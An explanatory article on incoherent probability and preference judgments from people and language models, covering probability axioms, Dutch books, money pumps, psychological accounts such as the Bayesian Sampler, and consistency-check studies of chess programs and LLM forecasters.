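# Repairing incoherent probability and preference judgments from language models and human raters

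## What incoherent judgments are and what repairing them means

A set of judgments is incoherent when they cannot all be right, whatever the facts are. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.40 that a candidate wins an election by at least 1% and 0.50 that the same candidate wins by at least 5%. Any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the second probability should not exceed the first. Or suppose a rater compares three essays two at a time and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These preferences are incoherent because no ranking of the essays agrees with all three.

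Both people and language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce judgments like these, and others act on them. People ask models how likely a flood or a recession is, and developers use raters' preferences to train new models. Repairing incoherent judgments means changing them so that they fit together, for instance by adjusting the forecaster's numbers until they obey the rules of probability, or by replacing the rater's circle of preferences with a single ranking. Such a repair always exists, but whether it makes the judgments better depends on what someone wanted them for.

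### The rules of probability

Probability theory rests on three axioms. As the philosopher Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, states them, no probability is negative, a statement that is true by logic alone has probability 1, and if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. With the usual definition of conditional probability added, these yield the rules that tests of forecasters mostly use:

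| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Complement | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Partition | If an event splits into parts that do not overlap, its probability is the sum of theirs |
| Nesting | If A cannot happen without B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Conditional probability | P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B) |

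The election forecaster breaks the nesting rule. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example of a language model breaking the partition rule. Andrews and Sarkar asked the model about a stock's return on a future day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. Andrews and Sarkar picked this case because it was unusually incoherent, so the gap is not typical.

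### Coherent lists of probabilities

A broken rule is easy to spot with two or three events, but for longer lists it helps to have one definition that covers every rule. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) calls the probabilities stated for a list of events coherent if at least one probability distribution assigns exactly those probabilities to those events. The distribution need not be unique or sensible.

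A table of 0s and 1s turns this definition into geometry. Each column stands for one way things could turn out, each row for an event, and a 1 marks that the event happens. For the election there are three columns:

| | Loses, or wins by under 1% | Wins by 1% to under 5% | Wins by 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by at least 1% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wins by at least 5% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A forecaster who was certain of the result would state one of the columns (0, 0), (1, 0) or (1, 1). An uncertain forecaster spreads nonnegative weights that sum to 1 over the columns. The probability of an event is then the total weight of the columns that have a 1 in its row. So the coherent lists are exactly the weighted averages of the columns, a set called their convex hull. Here the hull is a triangle whose corners are the three columns. It contains every pair of probabilities whose second number is no larger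 than its first, and the point (0.40, 0.50) lies just outside.

Hess and Levine work through a case with three rows: warm tomorrow, rainy tomorrow, and both. The four possible columns are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and their hull is a tetrahedron. Each of its four faces corresponds to an inequality. P(both) cannot be negative, cannot exceed P(warm), and cannot exceed P(rainy), and P(warm) + P(rainy) cannot exceed 1 + P(both). Someone who says 0.7 for warm, 0.6 for rainy and 0.2 for both violates only the last inequality. Any two of these numbers are coherent together, so checking them in pairs would not reveal the violation.

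For any finite list of events, the coherent set is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape in a space with one dimension per event. Because the set is convex, the average of two coherent lists of probabilities is also coherent. Conditional probabilities change the shape of the set. If a list includes P(A given B), P(B) and P(A and B), the third must equal the product of the first two, so the permitted values lie on a curved surface.

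Drawing up the table also requires knowing which outcomes are possible. For example, logic settles whether a particular 40-digit number is prime, so the table for the claim that it is prime has a single column, and the only coherent probability is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who has not done the calculation may have good reason to say 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* raises such cases against the view that rational people always obey the axioms. These cases matter less for elections and stock returns, where the logical relations between the events are obvious.

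### Dutch books

The best-known argument for coherence treats a stated probability as a betting price. A forecaster who says 0.7 is assumed to be willing to buy or sell, for 0.70, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that makes the forecaster lose money no matter which events happen. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite list of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it.

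Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5. A bettor sells the forecaster a ticket on each outcome at those prices, for 1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket pays 1, so the forecaster loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. If the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.5, the bettor would instead buy both tickets for 0.90 and collect 1. The same method works on the stock forecasts. The bettor buys tickets on the two narrow ranges for a total of 0.7833 and sells one on the wide range for 0.8167. The payouts cancel for every possible return, so the bettor keeps 0.0334.

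The 0/1 table shows why the theorem holds. If the stated list is a weighted average of the columns, then every ticket costs what it pays on average under those weights. Any combination of tickets therefore has an average gain of zero, so its gain cannot be positive in every column. If the list lies outside the hull, it violates one of the inequalities that bound the hull, and the bettor can use that inequality to work out which tickets to buy and sell. The election forecaster violates P(wins by at least 5%) ≤ P(wins by at least 1%), so the bettor sells the forecaster the 5% ticket for 0.50 and buys the 1% ticket from the forecaster for 0.40. The bettor keeps at least the 0.10 difference, because the 1% ticket pays out whenever the 5% ticket does.

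Both directions of the theorem matter because, as Hájek points out, the threat of a sure loss would be no reason to become coherent if coherent forecasters faced it too. The size of the guaranteed gain also measures how far a list is from coherence, and Andrews and Sarkar compute it with a linear program, a standard optimization method.

### Cycles and money pumps

For preferences, the condition comparable to the addition axioms of probability is transitivity, which means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The essay rater violates it most directly, with a cycle. One milder violation is to be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but still prefer A to C. The economist Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic argument against intransitive preferences covers only strict cycles, so it doesn't apply to cases like this.

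That argument is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates it with a job candidate in 1955 choosing among a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate goes by prestige when the salaries are close and by salary when they are far apart, so the candidate prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A dishonest dean offers A, then charges $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B and from B to A. The candidate is back at A and has lost $60.

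A candidate who foresaw the whole sequence would stop it. The candidate would see that accepting B leads to the last swap, and so to having A again with less money, and would keep C instead. Gustafsson answers with a different order of offers. The exploiter first offers to let the candidate keep A for good for a small fee. A candidate who declines can then swap A for B, and one who declines that too can swap A for C. The candidate reasons backwards. At the last step the candidate would choose C over A, so the middle step is a choice between B and C, and the candidate would choose B. The first step is therefore a choice between B and A minus the fee. If the fee is small enough, the candidate prefers to pay it, even though declining all three offers would have kept A for free.

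Some philosophers grant all this and still doubt that it shows irrationality. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz constructs a pump that works on people who look ahead, but argues that being open to exploitation does not by itself make cyclical preferences irrational. Hájek raises similar doubts about Dutch books, arguing that people can decline the bets and that the risk of losing money is a practical problem, which does not obviously make a belief defective as a belief. Repairing judgments does not require settling this dispute, because a set of bets that guarantees a loss still proves that the numbers are inconsistent, even if no one places the bets.

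### What a repair is for

Checking whether a repair has brought probabilities closer to the truth requires scoring them against what happened. The most common measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau described in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

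These are the scores of five forecasts for rain and no rain, the first of them incoherent:

| Rain, no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5 (incoherent) | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

A repair can aim to make the judgments agree with one another, to bring them closer to the truth, or to reflect what the source believes or wants. Agreement alone is easy to achieve without using the original judgments at all. For example, one could replace every pair of forecasts for an event and its complement with 0.5 and 0.5, or rank all essays alphabetically by title.

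Coherent judgments can still be inaccurate. The forecaster who gives 0.95 to rain and 0.05 to no rain is perfectly coherent but, on a dry day, does far worse than the incoherent one. In a more extreme example from Andrews and Sarkar, someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent on any set of questions. Conversely, Andrews (2026) observes in *Revealed Rationality* that a model's probabilities can match the frequencies of many events well and still contradict one another.

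One result links the two goals. Predd and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens, under the Brier score and a wide family of similar scores. In the table, the coherent pair nearest to the original, 0.6 and 0.4, scores better whether or not it rains, but only by 0.01. Someone who knew that 0.7 was sound and 0.5 was a mistake would do better to change the pair to 0.7 and 0.3, which improves the score by 0.08 if it rains. If 0.5 was not the mistake and the day stays dry, the same change worsens the score by 0.12.

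We can't tell from the inconsistency alone which number is wrong. The right values for the election forecaster's 0.40 and 0.50 might be 0.50 and 0.50, 0.40 and 0.40, or, if both numbers were wrong, 0.60 and 0.10. We know only that at least one of the stated probabilities is off by 0.05 or more. The essay rater's cycle doesn't show which verdict is wrong either. Reversing any one of the three verdicts produces a consistent ranking, and each reversal puts a different essay on top. A method that gives each essay a single score, such as the Bradley–Terry model, would have to score all three the same on this evidence.

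Fidelity means matching what the judge believes. If the weather forecaster firmly believes in a 0.7 chance of rain and carelessly gave 0.5 for no rain, then the faithful repair is 0.7 and 0.3, even if the day stays dry. An opinion pollster would want that answer, while a farmer deciding when to harvest would prefer the accurate one. With language models, it is unclear whether there is a belief to match. Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not reflect beliefs in any meaningful sense. Hess and Levine suggest that a model's beliefs, where it has any, come from internal rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. On that view, strong incoherence about a topic may mean that the model has no belief about it to recover.

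For preferences, the balance between truth and fidelity depends on the question. If the rater is judging which essay has fewer spelling mistakes, there is a correct answer, and a cycle means that at least one verdict is wrong. For the candidate with three contracts, the only standard is what the candidate wants, and if all three preferences in the cycle are sincere, any ranking of the contracts misreports at least one of them.

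## Why people and language models give incoherent probabilities

The right way to repair incoherent probabilities depends on their cause. Asking a person several times and averaging the answers brings them closer to coherence if the answers only vary from one occasion to the next, but it just gives a more precise estimate of a contradiction that the person's way of judging produces every time. Psychologists were studying these causes in people long before anyone tested a language model.

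### The conjunction fallacy

The best-known example is the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination, and then ranked several statements by probability. In some versions more than 80% of them ranked "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this ranking breaks the conjunction rule, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

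Some critics suspected that the wording caused the error. Participants might have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, or they might not use the word "probability" as mathematicians do. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) review experiments that guard against such readings, for instance by having people bet on the outcomes or by listing "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option. The rate of the fallacy then falls from the original 80% to between 10% and 50%, so the wording explains only part of the error.

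Tversky and Kahneman attributed the conjunction fallacy to people judging how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group. But the fallacy seems to have a more general cause, because people also commit it when they have no typical member to compare with, such as when they bet on unique future events or answer questions about imaginary aliens.

### Sums that should equal zero

Researchers designed the Linda problem to produce an error, so it is weak evidence of how people judge probabilities in general. A broader test is to ask for the probabilities of two events, A and B, and of their combinations, and then add and subtract the answers in ways that must give zero if the answers are coherent. These sums are called probability identities. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) lists eight that use no conditional probabilities. The table shows six, and swapping A and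 B in the third and fourth rows gives the other two.

| Identity (should equal 0) | Terms added minus terms subtracted |
|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B) | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 1 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) | 1 |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + 2P(A and B) − P(A) − P(B) | 2 |

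People's average answers follow the right-hand column. The first two sums are close to zero, the next two are positive, and the last two are about twice as large as the middle two. Someone who answered 0.5 to every question would show the most extreme form of this pattern, with sums of 0, 0.5 and 1. Real answers vary with the question, but they look like coherent probabilities shifted part of the way towards 0.5. The two leading explanations attribute this shift to different causes.

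### Coherent beliefs read out with noise

Costello and Watts propose that people follow probability theory but misread their own memories. In their model, a person remembers a set of past episodes, each with a flag that is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The person estimates the event's probability as the fraction of flags they read as 1. Each flag has a small chance d of being misread, in either direction.

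One might expect such errors to cancel out, but they don't. If an event is rare, most flags are 0, so there are many more chances to misread a 0 as a 1 than the reverse. For an event whose error-free probability would be P, the average answer is

P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP.

With d = 0.1, an event with P = 0.05 gets an average answer of 0.14, one with P = 0.9 gets 0.82, and one with P = 0.5 stays at 0.5. This bias is in the average, so averaging more answers from the same person does not remove it.

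The formula explains why the sums in the table average 0, d and 2d. In each identity, every added term adds d and every subtracted term subtracts d, while the parts that depend on P cancel because the underlying probabilities are coherent. The formula also explains why people's estimates for the parts of an event usually add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Suppose an event with P = 0.6 splits into four equally likely parts. With d = 0.1, the estimates average 0.22 for each part, for a total of 0.88, but 0.58 for the whole event. The estimates for an event and its complement still add up to 1 on average (0.14 and 0.86, for example), so the complement rule doesn't detect this bias.

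The conjunction fallacy can arise because individual answers scatter around their averages. The answer for "A and B" will sometimes land above the answer for A, most often when the two underlying probabilities are close. In the simple model this can happen at most half the time. To explain higher rates, Costello and Watts later assumed that people misread conjunctions more often than single events. If the misreading rate d is 0.1 for A and 0.15 for "A and B", and the underlying probabilities are 0.05 and 0.04, the average answers are 0.14 and 0.178, so the conjunction is rated higher even on average.

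### The Bayesian Sampler

Zhu and colleagues explain the same pull without any misreading. On their account, a person asked about an event recalls or imagines a small number of cases, N, and counts the number S in which the event happens. The obvious estimate is S/N, but with few cases it is often absurdly extreme. Someone who remembers four similar days, all dry, would conclude that rain is impossible. A sensible person allows for this by starting from a prior, an expectation about probabilities held before looking at any cases. With the symmetric prior that Zhu and colleagues use, called a Beta(β, β) distribution, the estimate becomes

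(S + β) / (N + 2β).

The person estimates the probability as if they had seen β extra cases in which the event happened and β in which it did not. With N = 4 days and β = 0.5, four dry days give a probability of rain of 0.5/5 = 0.1, and one rainy day in four gives 1.5/5 = 0.3.

These estimates are incoherent even when the person uses the same four days for every question. Suppose one day was rainy and cold, another was rainy but not cold, and the other two were dry. The estimates for "rainy and cold" and "rainy and not cold" are each 1.5/5 = 0.3 and sum to 0.6, but the estimate for "rainy" is 2.5/5 = 0.5. They differ because the person applies the prior twice in the sum and only once in the estimate for "rainy".

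The Bayesian Sampler gives the same answers on average as the noise account for single events, conjunctions and disjunctions, with β/(N + 2β) in place of d. In the example this is 0.5/5 = 0.1, the value of d used above. The two accounts interpret the pull differently. Zhu and colleagues consider it worthwhile because it makes estimates from small samples more accurate, though less coherent. They concede that using the same prior for simple and compound events is inconsistent, and that a slightly more complicated prior would give answers that were coherent on average. They suggest that people keep to the simple prior because everyday questions rarely make clear which events are simple and which are compound.

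The Bayesian Sampler also predicts how much answers should vary when someone answers the same question repeatedly. If an event never happens, every sample contains zero cases of it and the estimate is always the same. If it happens half the time, one sample of four may contain a single case and the next may contain three. The variance of the estimate is

N / (N + 2β)² × P(1 − P),

which is largest at P = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. With N = 4 and β = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.2 for an event with P = 0.5 and about 0.09 for one with P = 0.05. People's repeated answers show this arch. A model that computes a fixed answer and adds the same random error everywhere predicts a flat line instead. So does the original noise model, in which the person reads every episode in memory, though later versions draw a limited sample and produce an arch too.

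The arch has a different shape under each account. When an event never happens, misreading raises both the average answer and its variance. The Bayesian Sampler raises only the average, because the person gives the same answer every time (0.1 in the example). Its arch therefore falls to zero variance before the average reaches either end of the scale. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, found this narrower arch in the pooled data of four experiments in which people answered each question three times. The fits implied that people draw only about three to seven samples, with β between 0.24 and 0.35. The effect was statistically clear in only 76 of the 323 individual participants, which is unsurprising with three answers per question. Misreading may well operate alongside the prior.

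If either account is right, someone who knows d can reverse the pull by subtracting d from the average answer and dividing by 1 − 2d. In the example, this turns 0.14 back into 0.05. But if the Bayesian Sampler account is right, correcting a single answer this way is a bad idea, because it would turn an answer of 0.1 after four dry days into 0, the overconfident estimate that the prior was there to prevent.

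The formula also does not cover every human error. People give a different probability to "death from heart attack, cancer or other natural causes" than to "death from natural causes", apparently because the examples change which cases come to mind. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* notes that the basic model does not reproduce this effect, and undoing a pull towards 0.5 would not remove it.

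### A human pattern in early language models

Language models break the same identities. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2, all long since superseded. They used 12 pairs of weather events, such as rainy and cold, and 12 pairs of political and social events. They asked about each event and combination in a separate prompt, then computed the same eight identities from the answers. In all four models, as in people, the deviations grew with the surplus of added terms over subtracted ones. When they repeated each prompt five times, the variance of the answers also formed an arch. The larger model in each family was more coherent and less variable, but none was fully coherent.

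Zhu and Griffiths suggest that this comes from training models to predict the next word. Under certain assumptions, predicting the next word is equivalent to starting from a prior and inferring what process produced the text so far. The prior could pull probabilities towards the middle, as it does in the Bayesian Sampler. Zhu and Griffiths offer this as a conjecture, and their data fit the noise account equally well. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes another effect of the same training. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Models also state probabilities as text, so a similar bias towards common numbers could distort those probabilities, although the counting experiment doesn't test that.

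GPT-5 resembled people less than earlier models did. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked the model 78 questions about which candidate would win which states in the 2020 US election. They repeated the questions 553 times, each time describing a different human participant for the model to imitate. People committed the conjunction fallacy in 58.5% of their judgments, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. Of these fallacies, 37% of people's and only 0.5% of GPT-5's were double, meaning that the conjunction was judged more probable than both of its parts. GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates in a state added up to almost exactly 1, while people's missed by 0.25 on average.

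That last result may overstate the model's coherence. GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so it could often get one candidate's probability by subtracting the other's from 1. A stricter test would ask each question without showing the model its other answers.

### Noise and persistent incoherence in current models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran such a test in October 2026 on seven frontier models, putting the same 1,590 prompts to each. Every question went out in a separate call. The test uses the law of total probability: if exactly one of several possibilities z is true, then

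P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z).

Potash asked each model for an overall probability directly and also for all its components, then compared the direct answer with the one the components imply. In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt gives their track records. The correct probability that one of the sources is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if that source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Other items involved machine faults, tables of counts, and claims made up of several facts. Some items stated every number, while others used only words such as "usually". Potash built the items from known probabilities, so it could also score the answers for accuracy.

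Potash measures the gap, called the residual, in log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and they give more weight to differences near 0 and 1. If a model's components gave 0.307 but its direct answer was 0.40, the residual would be 0.41. Near 0.5, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

To find out how much of this was instability, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The calculation treats each residual as the sum of a fixed part that belongs to the question and a random part that changes with the wording:

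- Rewording noise² = the variance of a question's three residuals, averaged over all questions.
- Persistent incoherence² = the square of a question's mean residual, averaged over all questions, minus one third of rewording noise².

The subtraction is needed because a mean of three noisy numbers contains a third of the noise variance. Suppose a model's residuals on every question are −0.3, 0 and 0.3. The noise is 0.3, and because the mean is zero, the model has no persistent incoherence. The formula gives a slightly negative number, which Potash sets to zero. If the residuals are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 instead, the noise is 0.1 and the persistent part is 0.29.

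| Model | Mean residual (size) | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer | Correlation of residual with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 | 0.57 |
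| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 | 0.40 |

The mean residuals range from 0.08 to 0.37, or from 1.5 to 6.1 percentage points. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash look equally incoherent by this measure and have similar noise. But as the wording changes, GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero, while Gemini's scatter around values that differ from zero. With only 83 cases, the intervals overlap, so this contrast between the two models is suggestive at best. The three wordings are also very alike, so some of what counts as persistent here might change if someone rephrased the whole question.

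Almost all the models' residuals were close to zero on the artificial items that stated every number. The largest residuals came from claims that combined several facts, with the evidence described in words, where Haiku averaged 0.80 and Gemini 0.64. One of the rare mistakes on those artificial items shows how a persistent error can arise. Potash gave DeepSeek a table of battery tests and asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek answered 0.6735. That was the success rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, many of which came from a better production line. The right answer was 0.605, which is exactly what DeepSeek's own components implied. Averaging repeated answers doesn't correct this kind of error, because they all answer the wrong question.

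The persistent errors mostly varied from item to item, and the small overall biases differed between models. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its components implied, and Gemini's lower. No single correction, such as reversing a pull towards 0.5, would therefore fix them. Potash concludes that the errors probably come from each model's own training rather than a shared rule of thumb. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that next-word prediction makes all models incoherent in the same human way.

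Longer reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned least, but they also differ from the others in many other ways. A better test compares different wordings of the same question. Across wordings, the correlation between reasoning length and residual size ranged from −0.08 to 0.13 and was indistinguishable from zero for every model. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violate Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, but do far better when they can reason and run code. The two results are compatible because Filbry and colleagues compared models with and without these abilities, whereas Potash's models all reasoned and differed only in how much.

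Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. This is useful because anyone can compute a residual without knowing the truth. Part of the link is mechanical, because either the direct answer or the answer built from components must be off by at least half the gap between them. Always preferring one of the two would help some models and harm others. Where they clearly disagreed, the answer built from components was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

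### What averaging can remove

Potash's figures allow a rough estimate of how much repeated questioning could help. If the noise is independent from one wording to the next, averaging over 25 wordings divides it by five. GLM's typical residual, which combines noise and persistent incoherence, would then fall from about 0.54 to 0.15. Gemini's would fall from 0.57 to 0.30, and averaging over more wordings could never bring it below 0.28, its persistent part. Averaging has a similar limit for the person with d = 0.1 who judges an event and its four parts. Over a thousand occasions, the average answers would settle at 0.58 for the whole and 0.88 for the sum of the parts.

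## Measuring incoherence without knowing the answers

Potash could compare the models' answers with the truth because the test items came with known probabilities. Most questions people want forecasts for have no answer yet, and some never will. No one can score a forecast for 2040 today. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one will learn whether that person would have committed a crime if released. But anyone can test whether a forecaster's answers to related questions are consistent, because that only requires knowing how the questions are related.

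### Consistency checks

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave such tests a general form. They had in mind models so capable that people could no longer grade their individual decisions. A consistency check consists of two relations, P and Q. If a group of inputs stands in relation P, then the correct answers must stand in relation Q. A model f is consistent if its own answers always do so too:

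P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

Suppose we ask a model for the probability that Argentina will win the football World Cup and, separately, the probability that it will get past the group stage. A team can't win the tournament without getting past the group stage, so the second probability must be at least as high as the first. A model that answers 0.5 and 0.4 is incoherent, and we can see this without knowing anything about the team.

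A failed consistency check proves that at least one of the answers is wrong. For probabilities, this means that no single probability distribution could produce all the answers, so at least one differs from what an ideal forecaster would say. A forecast of 0.5 is not wrong merely because the event happens. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) observes that inconsistent forecasts can be easy to find but are not easy to correct without losing accuracy. This is partly because a failed check does not show which answer is wrong.

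Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one, because the answers may be consistent with each other but all wrong, and the model may fail on the next group of questions. Fluri and colleagues compare their method to software testing, where finding no bugs does not mean there are none.

The proof also works only if P holds. If two questions look like paraphrases but could have different outcomes, giving them different answers is not a mistake. Fluri and colleagues therefore mainly used rules that hold without exception, and checked machine-written paraphrases by hand.

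### Contradictions in a superhuman chess program

In 2023, chess was one of the few fields where programs were already far better than people. Few people can tell whether a strong program has evaluated a position correctly, but anyone who knows the rules can recognize two equivalent positions. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). They used four checks:

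- Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling should not change the evaluation.
- If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the evaluation.
- The evaluation should stay about the same after the move that Leela itself recommends.
- Exchanging White's and Black's positions should not matter if the player to move changes too.

The table shows how often the evaluations of two equivalent positions differed by more than a given amount. A difference of 0.5 equals the gap between an even position and one halfway to a certain win.

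| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or mirrored board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanged sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare but could be drastic. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%, because it gave White an opportunity for checkmate. Searching eight times as many positions before each evaluation reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

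The number of failures found also depends on the search method. Fluri and colleagues replaced the random pawnless boards with positions from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered them to make the inconsistency larger. A stronger version of Leela showed differences above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of these positions, compared with 0.05% of random ones. Small differences became less common, so the algorithm was finding severe failures rather than more failures of every kind. A low failure rate on random questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do when someone is trying to make it contradict itself.

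### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues ran similar tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. For example, forecasts of the men's 100-metre world record should never get slower from one year to the next. The rate of strong violations was much lower for GPT-4 on three of the four checks:

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
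| Paraphrases of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues asked the models the same question four times and found that randomness in the output explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations.

The bail test used the criminal records of 1,560 real suspects. For each suspect, Fluri and colleagues made ten altered records, with a more or less serious charge or a different number of earlier crimes. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5 denied bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. This rate is low compared with the forecasting tests, perhaps because each record had only a few features, so the model could apply a simple rule. Such a rule can be consistent even if it is legally unsound.

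The table doesn't show that GPT-4 was especially weak at Bayes' rule, because each check had its own scale and comparing them requires a common unit. For an event and its opposite, a violation counted as strong if the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by more than 0.2. Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), and the measure was the square root of the difference between the two products. If the products were 0.30 and 0.25, the measure would be 0.22, so a gap of only 0.05 would count as a strong violation.

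### Ten checks for forecasters

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, supplied such a unit and automated the whole test. They started with base questions about single events, taking 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and having a language model write another 1,000 from news articles. All of them resolved between May and August 2024, after the training data of every tested model ended, so the researchers could also score the forecasts for accuracy.

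They then had GPT-4o combine the base questions into tuples, small groups of logically related questions. One tuple asks whether the United States will pass a law on AI in energy management before 2028, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy before 2028, and whether both will happen. A model rated how relevant the questions were to each other, to avoid absurd combinations such as SpaceX's value given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another model call rejected tuples whose questions did not have the intended relation. The forecaster received each question in a separate query, so that it could not adjust one answer to fit another.

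The table lists the ten checks. The last column shows whether someone who answers 0.5 to every question would pass.

| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | passes |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | passes |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B | passes |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | passes |
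| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | passes |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | passes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | fails |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | fails |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | fails |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | passes |

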